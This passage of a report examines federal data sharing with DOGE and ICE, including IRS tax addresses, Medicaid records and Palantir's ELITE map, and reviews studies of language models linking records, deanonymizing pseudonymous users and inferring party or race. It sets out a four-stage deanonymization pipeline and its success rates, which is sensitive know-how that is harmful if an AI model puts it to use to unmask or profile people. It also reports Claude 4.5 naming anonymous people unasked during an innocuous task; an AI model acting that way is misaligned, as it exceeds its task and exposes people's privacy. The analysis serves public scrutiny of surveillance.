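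They argued instead that the case was moot. By December 2025 only five DOGE staff still worked at OPM, none of them with access to the data, and the agency had adopted new security procedures. DOGE's temporary organization then expired in July 2026. Cote rejected the argument because the order that created DOGE also set up a U.S. DOGE Service, which did not expire, and the work could continue. She also thought OPM had timed its changes to meet court deadlines (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026).

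The mootness argument has some force, since a court cannot end access that has already ended. But if courts accepted it here, an agency could let staff copy its files and then avoid a ruling by ending their access before a judge decided the case. Ending access also doesn't remove any copies that DOGE staff may still hold.

Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers want her to order the deletion of any data that DOGE staff took. In the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ask her to stop OPM from giving employees access to records on the grounds that they have a "need to be prepared" for future events. That would rule out giving staff access to whole databases in case they later find a use for them. The workers won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions but not award damages.

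### How fast data moved and how slowly review followed

If each of the Numident's 450 million entries takes up 1,000 bytes, the whole file would be 450 gigabytes, small enough for a large thumb drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in an hour. The true size may be several times larger, but copying it would still take hours, while review of DOGE's access took months or years.

| What happened | When | Review or disclosure | Time between |
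|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE team member emails the encrypted file | March 3, 2025 | Government tells the court, January 16, 2026 | 319 days |
| DOGE team member sends the Voter Data Agreement | March 24, 2025 | Government tells the court, January 16, 2026 | 298 days |
| Workers sue over access to OPM's records | February 11, 2025 | Court rules the access unlawful, October 20, 2026 | 616 days |

Hollander issued a restraining order much faster, 27 days after the Social Security lawsuit began. But by then a team member had sent the encrypted file, and others had been using Cloudflare for ten days. In August 2025, Hollander told the lawyers that "the horse has left the barn"; the Supreme Court had by then restored DOGE's access.

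### The controls that failed

Social Security's rule limiting employees to the records they needed was the first safeguard to fail, because the agency's acting head could waive it. Borges alleges that when one executive refused to give DOGE a database it wanted to share with Homeland Security, a DOGE affiliate had him removed from the building. If that is true, a career official did apply the rule.

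Monitoring also failed. An official swore in March 2025 that the agency continuously monitored its network and tracked access to all records, but it did not learn about the use of Cloudflare until a review that began months later. Its procedures for approving data exchanges failed because they depended on staff submitting agreements for review. At the Treasury, no control stopped an employee from emailing unencrypted payment data.

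Social Security's access records were more useful because investigators could later use them to establish that a team member had searched the Numident until about 9:30 a.m. on March 24, and that one of the grants of access made after the restraining order had never been used. They could not do the same for data that had left the agency's systems.

Bisignano says the agency has since appointed officials to oversee risk and security. It now requires encryption on USB drives, monitors large uploads, and flags messages containing personal data. These measures should make it harder for an employee to remove data unnoticed. They would do less to stop a future agency head from granting a team access to everything, which is how the DOGE team got the data.

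## Linked records and AI in immigration enforcement and the monitoring of speech

Immigration enforcement is the clearest case since 2025 of officials using civilian agencies' records to find particular people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, obtained addresses from tax and Medicaid files, and its officers used a map built by the software company Palantir to choose where to make arrests. Over the same period, ICE and the State Department looked for foreign students who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. Trump's order on information silos encouraged data sharing in general, but the tax and Medicaid transfers relied on older laws, and courts have ruled on both transfers.

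ICE used civilian records to find people it wanted to deport, but the best-documented search for protesters started from names on a public website.

| Program | Use of AI | Civilian records joined in | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses sent to ICE | None described | Tax records | Court records |
| Medicaid data sent to DHS | None described | Medicaid records | Court records, press reports |
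| ELITE, a map of people to arrest | Language models extract addresses from criminal records | Addresses from the federal health department | Leaked user guide, sworn testimony, official list of AI systems |
| ImmigrationOS, a deportation management system | Press reports call it an AI platform | Unclear | Contract |
| "Catch and Revoke" reviews of visa holders | Officials said AI would review social media | Unclear | Anonymous officials |
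| ICE reports on student protesters | None described | None described beyond immigration records | Trial testimony |
| Face scans of protesters and observers | Facial recognition | Not shown | Lawsuit, an officer's remark |

### How ICE obtained tax addresses

Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, which give the IRS a recent address. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, after Watergate. One exception lets the IRS give some information, without a court order, to federal officers "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation. The officers' agency must send a written request that includes the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS manual therefore told staff to refuse any request that sought only an address.

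Talwani (2026), in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, a federal court order, traces what happened when ICE asked anyway.

| Date of request, 2025 | People ICE asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 18 | About 700,000 | Led to negotiations between the agencies |
| June 5 | 7,615,279 | IRS rejected it on June 7 |
| June 24 | About 7.3 million | IRS found it deficient |
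| June 27 | About 1.28 million | IRS sent 47,289 addresses on August 7 |

The IRS and ICE signed an agreement on April 7, and ten days later the IRS deleted the rule against address-only requests from its manual. The agreement covered people under criminal investigation, mainly for willfully staying more than 90 days after a final deportation order. But ICE's first June request covered what it called "the full alien population", and the stated goal was to "enrich the data with relevant address data". ICE cited the crime of improper entry, which people who arrived on a valid visa and overstayed have not committed. The IRS rejected two requests before accepting one about a sixth the size of the first, so its review had some effect.

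According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), 42,695 of the 47,289 matches came from one of the IRS's two matching methods. That method required the first name, last name and taxpayer number in ICE's file to match IRS records. For the address, the software checked only that ICE's field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code, and did not compare the address with IRS records.

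In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of the addresses ICE had supplied were incomplete, with entries such as "Unknown Address" or no street name. It estimated that ICE had supplied no usable address for less than 5% of the 47,289 people, or fewer than about 2,400. Two weeks later, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026). Her count is higher because it includes everyone whose address the IRS disclosed without comparing it with the one ICE supplied.

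Neither figure measures how many matches were false. Agreement on a full name and taxpayer number is strong evidence that two records belong to the same person, much stronger than the name and birth date that states used to compare voter rolls. The taxpayer number would separate most people who share a name, a concern for the plaintiffs in Massachusetts, who pointed out that nearly half of Korean Americans share one of three surnames. Their concern about shared homes is harder to answer, because a correct address can lead officers to a household where the person they want lives with relatives, or has moved out while others remain.

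ICE compared the results with its own list and found about 33,000 updated addresses, roughly 70% of those it received. An official said in a sworn statement that the data was stored on the government computer of a "lead architect", who alone had access. The official also said that ICE had not loaded the data into the databases named in its agreement with the IRS, but did not say in the statement whether the architect was a government employee or a contractor. The statement is evidence against the assumption that tax addresses had already reached ICE officers' phones.

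The Social Security Administration also sent ICE tens of thousands of immigrants' addresses after a request in February 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*. Talwani did not find enough evidence that the agency had shared, or was likely to share, tax information with ICE. The addresses may not have been tax information, because Social Security holds addresses that do not come from tax returns.

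### Three lawsuits over the tax data

The main legal question is whether the exception lets the IRS disclose an address when ICE wants only the address. Under a 1982 amendment, a taxpayer's identity does not count as protected "taxpayer return information" for this exception, and the law defines identity to include a mailing address. A White House lawyer explained at the time that the amendment would let the IRS include names and addresses when it sent other information, such as papers seized from a suspect. On that view, a request for an address alone falls outside the exception.

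The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that view on February 24, 2026, in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. It called the text "crystal clear" and held that the agreement was probably lawful as written. The judges stressed that they were not ruling on how the agencies had carried it out.

That was the issue in a second case, brought by a taxpayer-advice nonprofit, a small-business association and two unions. Kollar-Kotelly blocked the transfers in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The government had told her that a single ICE employee received all the IRS's responses. The plaintiffs argued that one person could not be personally engaged in that many investigations. Government lawyers replied that an investigation can begin with "a high-level view of agency data".

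On September 8, 2026, the appeals court upheld her order. It held that the exchange probably broke the law because ICE did not have to supply an address and the IRS did not limit disclosure to people working on the cases. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the judges also warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful violations. The two appeals rulings are compatible because the IRS may disclose addresses in response to a proper request but had not received one.

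In the third case, Talwani barred ICE and DHS on February 5 from using the addresses they already had. She found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations separate from ordinary deportation work (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). ICE's own evidence supports her finding, since the agency stated that officers who cannot build a criminal case pursue detention and deportation instead. The government appealed, arguing that noncitizens must already give DHS their current address and that the IRS was correcting its mistakes. The appeal was pending in mid-September, with argument scheduled for October 7.

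The government's point about current addresses makes the disclosure itself look less harmful, but it does not cover the effect on tax filing. The lead plaintiff, a community group in New Bedford that helps immigrants file returns, said it was losing clients. If people stop filing because they fear arrest, the Treasury loses revenue and the IRS's addresses become less useful to ICE.

### Medicaid records

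Immigrants without legal status generally cannot enroll in full Medicaid, but the program pays hospitals for their emergency care and so keeps records on some of them. In June 2025, federal health officials gave DHS Medicaid data from several states. In July, they agreed to let ICE search records on about 79 million enrollees, the Associated Press reported. Officials said they wanted to keep ineligible people from receiving benefits, but the agreement was meant to help ICE locate people.

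Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria of San Francisco blocked ICE from using their residents' data because the agencies had not properly explained the change. On December 29 he allowed ICE to receive basic details from those states, including addresses, birth dates and immigration status. He kept the block on medical records because the government had not made clear what it would take or why. Addresses are the most useful of these data for locating someone, so the December ruling gave ICE most of what it needed to find people.

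### From ImmigrationOS to a map on a phone

ICE has used Palantir's software to manage its investigations since 2014. In April 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth about $30 million for an extension called ImmigrationOS, according to heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system* (2026). It is supposed to help officers identify, prioritize and arrest people for deportation. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) calls ImmigrationOS an AI platform and says the contract runs through 2027. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some Palantir employees had discussed whether the company should end the contract if ICE used the software for extrajudicial actions. DHS declined to answer the newspaper's questions about ImmigrationOS.

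The news site 404 Media obtained the user guide for ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). *Palantir's surveillance tech allegedly fuels 'indiscriminate' and 'violent' ICE operations* (Cox, 2026) describes how an officer selects a person from a map of potential targets. ELITE then shows the person's name, photo, Alien Registration Number, birth date and full address, along with the source of the address and an "address confidence score" out of 100. Supervisors can approve people for arrest in the same tool.

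The sources of addresses include the Department of Health and Human Services, the immigration service within DHS, and "CLEAR", which is probably Thomson Reuters' commercial data product. Fortune reports that the health department provides Medicaid data.

The score depends on which source supplied the address and how recent it is. The guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25. Those decimals suggest more precision than the description supports, since Cox reports the two inputs but no formula and no test of how often addresses with a given score are right. If a score of 77.25 meant a 77.25% chance that the address was right, about 23 of every 100 such addresses would be wrong. The score also rates only the address, so a person with a score of 98.95 might be a citizen.

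ELITE's documented use of AI is narrower than "AI targeting" implies. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the department's 2025 inventory of AI systems, says commercial language models only extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The inventory does not mention the score, which a simple formula could produce without AI. DHS rated the system "not high-impact" because officers review the addresses before acting, so it is exempt from the extra safeguards that federal policy requires for high-impact AI. That reasoning suits the extraction step but hardly applies to the map, which can influence an officer's choice of street before any review of an individual case.

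### What officers in Oregon said about ELITE

Sworn testimony in a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in Oregon shows how officers used the map. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarizes Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's February 27, 2026, ruling. One officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus". The term could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities, and could include people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens. According to testimony, ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate".

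Officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn that one of them called "target rich". They looked up license plates, saw a man get into a van whose registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. The registration record, even if correct, identified only the van's owner. Another officer photographed a woman and searched for her face using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The app returned only a "similar person", and a second search returned someone else.

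In *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, Kasubhai found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests and ordered it to stop making warrantless arrests without first assessing whether each person was likely to flee. The government said a January memo from ICE's acting director already required this, and it appealed on April 6, according to Yoder (2026). The software was not the only problem. An agent testified that his team had been told verbally to aim for eight arrests a day, which would encourage officers to act on weak leads from any source.

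In May 2026 a senior ICE official said at a trade show that Palantir's systems effectively gave officers a list of 20 million people on their iPhones, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. A year earlier, ICE's "full alien population" was 7.6 million. The two figures may count different things, but the gap is consistent with the testimony that ELITE included people ICE had no power to deport.

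### Palantir's defense

In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Palantir (2026) denied building a "master database" and said that each government customer's system is legally and technically separate. It said that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and compiles information on whether a court order or legal status prevents someone's deportation. According to the letter, ICE can add only data it has authority to use, and an "indelible audit log" records every interaction with the platform.

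EFF replied that it had never alleged a single central database. Its concern was that officers could query several agencies' data through one screen, which for them might be no different in practice from using a single database. EFF's position is the stronger one because data can be consolidated without being held in one database. Palantir's denial may be entirely accurate and still not address that concern.

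The company's account of whom ELITE targets is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The leaked guide includes instructions for turning off filters and displaying "all targets within a Special Operations dataset", and the Oregon officers used the map to choose a place rather than to find a named fugitive. But the guide does not show how often officers turned the filters off, and the testimony concerns only one state.

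EFF also objected that Palantir had named no legal basis for using Medicaid data. Chhabria's December ruling provides a legal basis for using addresses, but EFF's broader complaint is that being legal is not enough. EFF argued that audit logs protect people only if someone reads them and acts on them. Palantir says that logs help customers investigate misuse, but it did not say what reports of misuse it had received from its work with ICE or what it had changed in response. A log could show that an officer opened a person's file, but not whether the officer had a good reason for choosing that person's street.

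### "Catch and Revoke" and *AAUP v. Rubio*

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke". Senior officials said it would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Staff would also check government databases for visa holders who had been arrested and read news reports and lawsuits about campus protests.

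Immigration law allows the government to revoke a visa for endorsing terrorism, but both software and officials can fail to distinguish that from criticism of Israel or opposition to the war in Gaza. The officials who described the program spoke anonymously, and their statements are evidence of a plan to use AI but do not show which visas the department canceled as a result.

Better evidence came from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association. In July 2025 Judge William Young held a nine-day trial in Boston. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE intelligence official, testified that his office had moved analysts from other work into a "tiger team" to investigate student protesters. The team looked into more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators profile people they accuse of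 hatred of Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 people and sent the reports to the State Department.

That testimony describes analysts working through a list that outsiders had compiled. The analysts did not need AI to read a million posts, and they did not need tax or Medicaid files to find out who had protested. The IRS's Special Service Staff had worked in much the same way when it took names from the FBI. Better record linkage would not have protected the students. Rumeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, lost her visa and spent weeks in detention after the government correctly identified her as having co-written a student newspaper article that criticized the university's response to the war.

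On September 30, 2025, Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment. He found that they had singled out a few pro-Palestinian noncitizens for deportation and pursued them publicly to frighten others into silence. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. The holding matters particularly for students on visas, because the Privacy Act's ban on keeping records of First Amendment activity protects only citizens and permanent residents.

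In January 2026 Young ordered a remedy that covers only members of the two associations. If the government had worsened a member's immigration status after the lawsuit began, courts would presume that it was retaliating for the member's speech unless officials proved otherwise.

### Protesters and citizens in 2026

The evidence that officials used such tools on protesters in 2026 is weaker. EFF cites an incident in which an officer scanned the faces of protesters and observers and threatened to add them to a "nice little database". Palantir said it was not involved in any database of protesters and knew of none, and DHS has denied keeping a database of domestic terrorists. The remark shows that an officer used the idea of a database to intimidate people who were watching the police, but it does not establish that the database exists.

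An ACLU lawsuit alleges that ICE and Customs and Border Protection used facial recognition while stopping Minnesotans without suspicion, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*. The Oregon testimony confirms that ICE officers use this form of AI on the street, but the woman they photographed there was a target of immigration enforcement, not a protester.

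Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, makes the broadest claim. In the foreword to her office's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, she writes that the government is recording protected speech with facial recognition and social media scanning, and merging the results with IRS, Social Security and Medicaid data. Each part of the claim has some support, since ICE officers scan faces and ICE has obtained addresses from civilian agencies. But the court records and the leaked guide do not show officials combining the face scans and addresses to build files on protesters.

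Members of the public can also bring someone to ICE's attention. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a DHS inventory entry, describes a language model that summarizes tips submitted online and helps staff find the urgent ones. A neighbor could report someone for their politics, and an analyst would see the model's summary before the tip itself. The entry is not evidence that ICE selects tips for their political content.

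## Experiments on language models that identify people and infer their politics

ICE's tools use language models for fairly modest tasks, such as extracting addresses and summarizing tips. Researchers have tested models on harder tasks that a political profile could depend on. The models are very good at deciding whether two records describe the same person, can identify some people from their pseudonymous writing, and are much less accurate at inferring someone's party.

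### Deciding whether two records match

Language models help most when records are messy. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested them on pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. The full collection has 755,540 pairs, more than a third of which are records of people. For most pairs, human analysts had decided whether the two records matched.

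The rule-based program that the analysts' organization had been using found 99.4% of the true matches, but 15.5% of its links were false. A language model small enough to run on an organization's own computers found 97.9% of the true matches, and 1.4% of its links were false. The rule-based program gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list of banned persons who had the same name but different fathers and national ID numbers.

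These error rates would not hold in a search of a whole population, where true matches are much rarer. The test used pairs that software had already picked out as similar, and 77% of them were true matches.

Ordinary American voter records leave less room for improvement. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) used names and birth years to search a million records from the 2025 voter file for 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address between 2023 and 2025. In one version of the test, Dasanaike removed the true records for a fifth of them to see whether each program would link those voters to other people's records.

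| Program | Links that were right | True matches found | Voters with no record whom it linked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastLink (statistical) | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.8% |
| Splink (statistical) | 97.3% | 93.4% | 8.8% |
| Simple spelling comparison | 98.0% | 93.9% | 4.5% |
| EnsembleLink (small language models) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 6.5% |
| fuzzylink (GPT-5.2) | 99.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |

Both statistical programs use the Fellegi-Sunter model. EnsembleLink, which Dasanaike wrote, shortlists up to 60 candidates for each voter, then ranks them with small language models and spelling comparisons. Fuzzylink uses GPT-5.2 to label some of the pairs and learns a matching rule from those labels.

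The differences are small, and fuzzylink's lead depended on using GPT-5.2 to classify pairs from the test itself. When Dasanaike trained fuzzylink on separate examples, it did slightly worse than both statistical programs. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), which simulates a census based on linked registers, likewise notes that the Fellegi-Sunter model still generally performs best in comparisons.

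Dasanaike chose the cutoffs for every program except fuzzylink by using records with known answers, which few agencies have. With a standard cutoff, EnsembleLink linked too many voters who had no true match. Its F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of matches found, fell from 96.1 to 89.2, while fastLink's fell only from 95.6 to 95.1.

Language models have a clear advantage when the same name appears in very different forms. In a test on names of people, places and organizations in six languages, EnsembleLink found about 70% of the English equivalents, against 4% for fastLink. This could matter for immigration files, which contain many transliterated names. EnsembleLink also matched records when a clerk had swapped the first name and surname. The statistical programs did four to six points better with nicknames, though.

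Slowness used to be a strong reason not to use language models for this work. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested them on pairs of organization names and street addresses. The models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best spelling-based method and found 11% more true matches, but took over 10,000 times as long. GPT-4o helped write the near-matches in the test, so results might differ with real clerical errors.

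The usual solution is to let a faster method handle the easy cases. When Allen and Hatfield sent only the uncertain pairs to the language models, the run time fell by 45% with no loss of accuracy. EnsembleLink, which also starts with a quickly made shortlist, took ten minutes on one graphics processor to search a million records for 1,000 voters. Dasanaike's timings imply that matching two lists of 10 million people would take one processor two to three weeks, or 100 processors a few hours. Running fuzzylink on the North Carolina voters cost about $2 in fees. Neither cost nor speed would therefore stop a federal agency from using these methods.

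### Finding the author of a pseudonymous account

Matching voter records requires names. People who post under a pseudonym leave no name, but they may mention their job, city, school and hobbies over hundreds of comments. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that uses these details in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarizes the facts that might distinguish them.
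2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. **Compare.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. **State confidence.** The system scores each match and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but finds fewer people.

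In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct matches because each person had publicly linked the two accounts. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts before searching.

The system found 45.1% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of its matches were right. An older statistical method found 0.1%. The researchers also tested agents that searched the open web, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

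| Test by Lermen and colleagues | People | Share found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit users, earlier posts to later posts | 5,000 | about a third | 99% |
| Reddit users, one movie forum to others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Hacker News users, open web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users discussing careers, open web | 36 | 25% | 90% |
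| Academics on Reddit, open web | 25 | 52% | 72% |

The system finds a much larger share of users when they reveal more. In the movie test, with precision set at 90%, it found 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

The comparison with the older method overstates how good language models are at matching. That method was designed for tidy data, such as movie ratings with dates, and could use little of what forum posts contain. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested both on tidy data, trying to find Netflix users in a pool of 1,000 from a few slightly altered ratings. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found 99.0% of the users and the older method up to 98.8%. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53.3%. The main advance is therefore that software can now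 identify people from ordinary writing, which previously required a human investigator.

Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes identify people without being asked. In one set of 20 cases, Claude 4.5 received two sources and an innocuous task, and in 16 cases it linked an anonymous record to a named person. An analyst who asks for a summary of anonymous complaints could therefore receive the name of a person who complained.

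Newer models can do much of this with simple web searches. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could name the real people behind 822 artificial interviews, which were based on people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best setups each identified 47% to 48% of them. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their requests.

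Masking names gave limited protection. Wen and Li chose 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organizations. Average accuracy fell only from 75% to 62%, because a job, a project and a period of time can identify someone even without names.

### Inferring party from text and names

An agency that holds a voter file with party registration can look up many people's party. It would need to infer the party of people who are not registered and of voters in states that do not record party affiliation.

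*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of whether language models can infer personal traits from text. The models were given Reddit comments and asked to infer traits such as age, income and location, but not political party.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models can infer a person's party. The test used 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated that they were Republicans or Democrats, and 1,992 Reddit users. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 scores; random guessing would score about 50.

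| Text given to GPT-4o | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| Several nonpolitical texts by one person | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| Several political texts by one person | 75.0 | 82.9 |

A single text reveals little. Older programs trained for this task scored up to 61.2 on single Debate.org texts, only slightly below GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better when the researchers combined its guesses about several texts and relied on the most confident ones. Scores also varied by subject, reaching 74.2 for arguments about religion, nearly as high as for politics, but were lower for sports, music and fashion.

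The Reddit scores probably overstate how well this would work on the public. The researchers chose Reddit users from the popular commenters in a conservative forum and a Democratic one, and inferred each user's party from the forum. Such people are likely to be more partisan than most. The Debate.org scores are a better guide because those users stated their own party, though people who join a debating site aren't typical of the public either.

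Both samples were split about evenly between the parties and left out everyone who supports neither. Precision would fall for the smaller party in an area where the other party has far more supporters. If a model is right about 80% of each party's supporters in a town that is 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, then out of every 100 people it would correctly label eight Republicans but also label 18 Democrats as Republicans. Only 31% of the people it labeled Republican would be Republicans.

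Models that can browse the web may need only an account name to guess a user's traits. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) compared models' guesses about X users with what those users had stated in a survey. The models got political orientation wrong more often than any other trait. They even guessed the traits of people with suspended accounts, for whom they had only a name and a profile picture.

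A profiler with no text could use demographics instead, for example by guessing race from a name and then party from race. Dasanaike tested the first step on Florida voters, who report their race when they register. Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly guessed the race of 83.8% of them from their full name and county, compared with 78.0% for the best version of the standard statistical method.

Accuracy differed by group. Gemini correctly identified 92% of Hispanic voters, 88% of white voters, 82% of Black voters and 73% of Asian voters. The older GPT-4.1 mini correctly identified 91% of white voters but only 49% of Black voters. A profiler who used GPT-4.1 mini and assumed that Black voters were Democrats would fail to apply that assumption to about half of them.

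The standard method of inferring race relies on the racial makeup of a neighborhood, so it tends to label Black people in wealthy areas as white. Using Gemini nearly halved this known bias in three states, but did not help for Hispanic voters.

The second step, from race to party, adds its own errors because every racial group contains supporters of both parties. Estimates for whole groups can also be wrong. Dasanaike used a program trained on a language model's guesses about race to estimate how much racial groups differed in party registration. In all six cases, the true difference fell outside the program's margin of error.

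GPT-4o was already old when Lee and colleagues published, and current models may infer party better, though progress on other tasks does not guarantee this. In Dasanaike's comparison of 35 models, GPT-6 Luna guessed race less accurately than GPT-4o in all four states. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labeled 91% of the voters white, although only a quarter were.

### Whether stated confidence is reliable

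If a model's confidence is reliable, an official can act only on its most confident guesses, which makes a system with mediocre overall accuracy much more useful for profiling.

For six setups in Wen and Li's test, confidence ratings were a good guide to whether a proposed name was right. Between 18% and 45% of all the names these setups proposed were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked "High" or "Very High" confidence. When GPT-4o inferred political party, it also did better on texts it was more confident about, scoring no better than chance on the ones it was least sure about and above 80 on the ones it was surest about.

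However, the accuracy of answers with the same label can vary with the model and its tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 97% of its "Very High" answers but only 44% of its "High" ones. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost access to web search, the accuracy of its "Very High" answers fell from 99% to 55%.

Numerical probabilities have similar problems. Dasanaike found that GPT-4o's stated probabilities for race differed from how often it was right by an average of 16 percentage points, mostly because the model was overconfident. For the statistical record-linkage programs, the gap was one or two points on North Carolina voters. An official could use a language model's confidence to decide which cases to check first, but should not treat "95% sure" as a 95% chance until someone has tested that model on similar cases with known answers.

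High precision is hardest to verify when true matches are rare. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account in the pool, a version of their system could find 9% of those people with 90% precision. Their experiment is too small to establish this. In a million searches, 100 people would have an account on average and the system would correctly match nine of them, so 90% precision would allow only one false match. The researchers tested about 5,000 people who had no match, and a sample of that size could easily have produced no errors even if the false-match rate were hundreds of times higher.

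### How errors combine

A profile can be wrong because it uses another person's records or because the model misreads the right ones. Suppose 95% of links are right, and the model infers the correct party for 80% of correctly linked people. Then

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

so 76% of the profiles are right for the right reason. The overall accuracy is at least 76%, but to find it, one must also know how often the model happens to be right about people whose profile uses a stranger's records.

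If the two parties are equally common and the stranger's politics are unrelated to the person's own, half of the wrongly linked profiles will name the right party by chance, which adds 2.5 points for a total of 78.5%. The total would be higher if false links tended to join relatives, who often share a party, but it could not exceed 81% even if every wrongly linked profile named the right party.

The 80% accuracy rate must also be measured on people like those in the file. People who post little may be harder to link to their posts, and their politics may be harder to infer, so a rate measured on frequent posters would be too high for them.

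These figures exclude people for whom the system finds no match. At the rates in the LinkedIn test, a search for 1,000 people would link about 451 correctly and five wrongly, leaving 544 without a profile. If the model then inferred party correctly for 80% of the correct links, about 361 profiles would have both the link and the party correct. Omitting so many people would be a serious flaw in a survey of public opinion, but it would matter much less to an official who wanted a few hundred opponents to investigate.

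### Volunteers, public figures and government files

Most of the people in the re-identification tests had made themselves easy to find. Lermen and colleagues needed people who had linked their own accounts, and Wen and Li used people who had introduced themselves to strangers on Reddit and linked to their websites.

The success rate was far lower for a more ordinary group. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found verifiable evidence for 53 identifications, or 4.2%. Neither figure is exact, because the researchers had no list of the true names. Some correct guesses may have been impossible to confirm, and some confirmed ones may be wrong.

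Some of the test material may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit. Three of the models in Wen and Li's test identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, presumably from their training data. An agency could use that knowledge too, but it would not help with someone who has never appeared online. Memorization is a less likely explanation for Dasanaike's results on race, because the models also beat the standard method in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files are never posted publicly.

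Government records played a small part in these experiments. Dasanaike used voter files, and Smith and colleagues used sanctions lists, but none of the tests described here linked tax, benefit or immigration records to social media posts. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

The LinkedIn test is the closest to what an agency could do, because it began with named people and their work histories. Tax records list most workers' employers, so an agency could compile partial work histories for far more people than use LinkedIn. A larger pool would make the search harder. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system would find about 27% of people among 100 million candidates at 90% precision, but this is a rough projection from tests on at most 89,000 candidates. Government files would also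 supply birth dates, addresses and family members. LinkedIn profiles usually lack these details, which could rule out many false matches.

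## Voter files, political targeting and what federal records would add

Commercial vendors sell campaigns voter files, built mainly from public records, that include a party score for most registered voters. A campaign therefore rarely needs a language model to guess a voter's party. These files are the ordinary, lawful form of political profiling in the United States, so the value of federal records to a campaign depends on what the files already contain.

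### How a campaign builds a voter file

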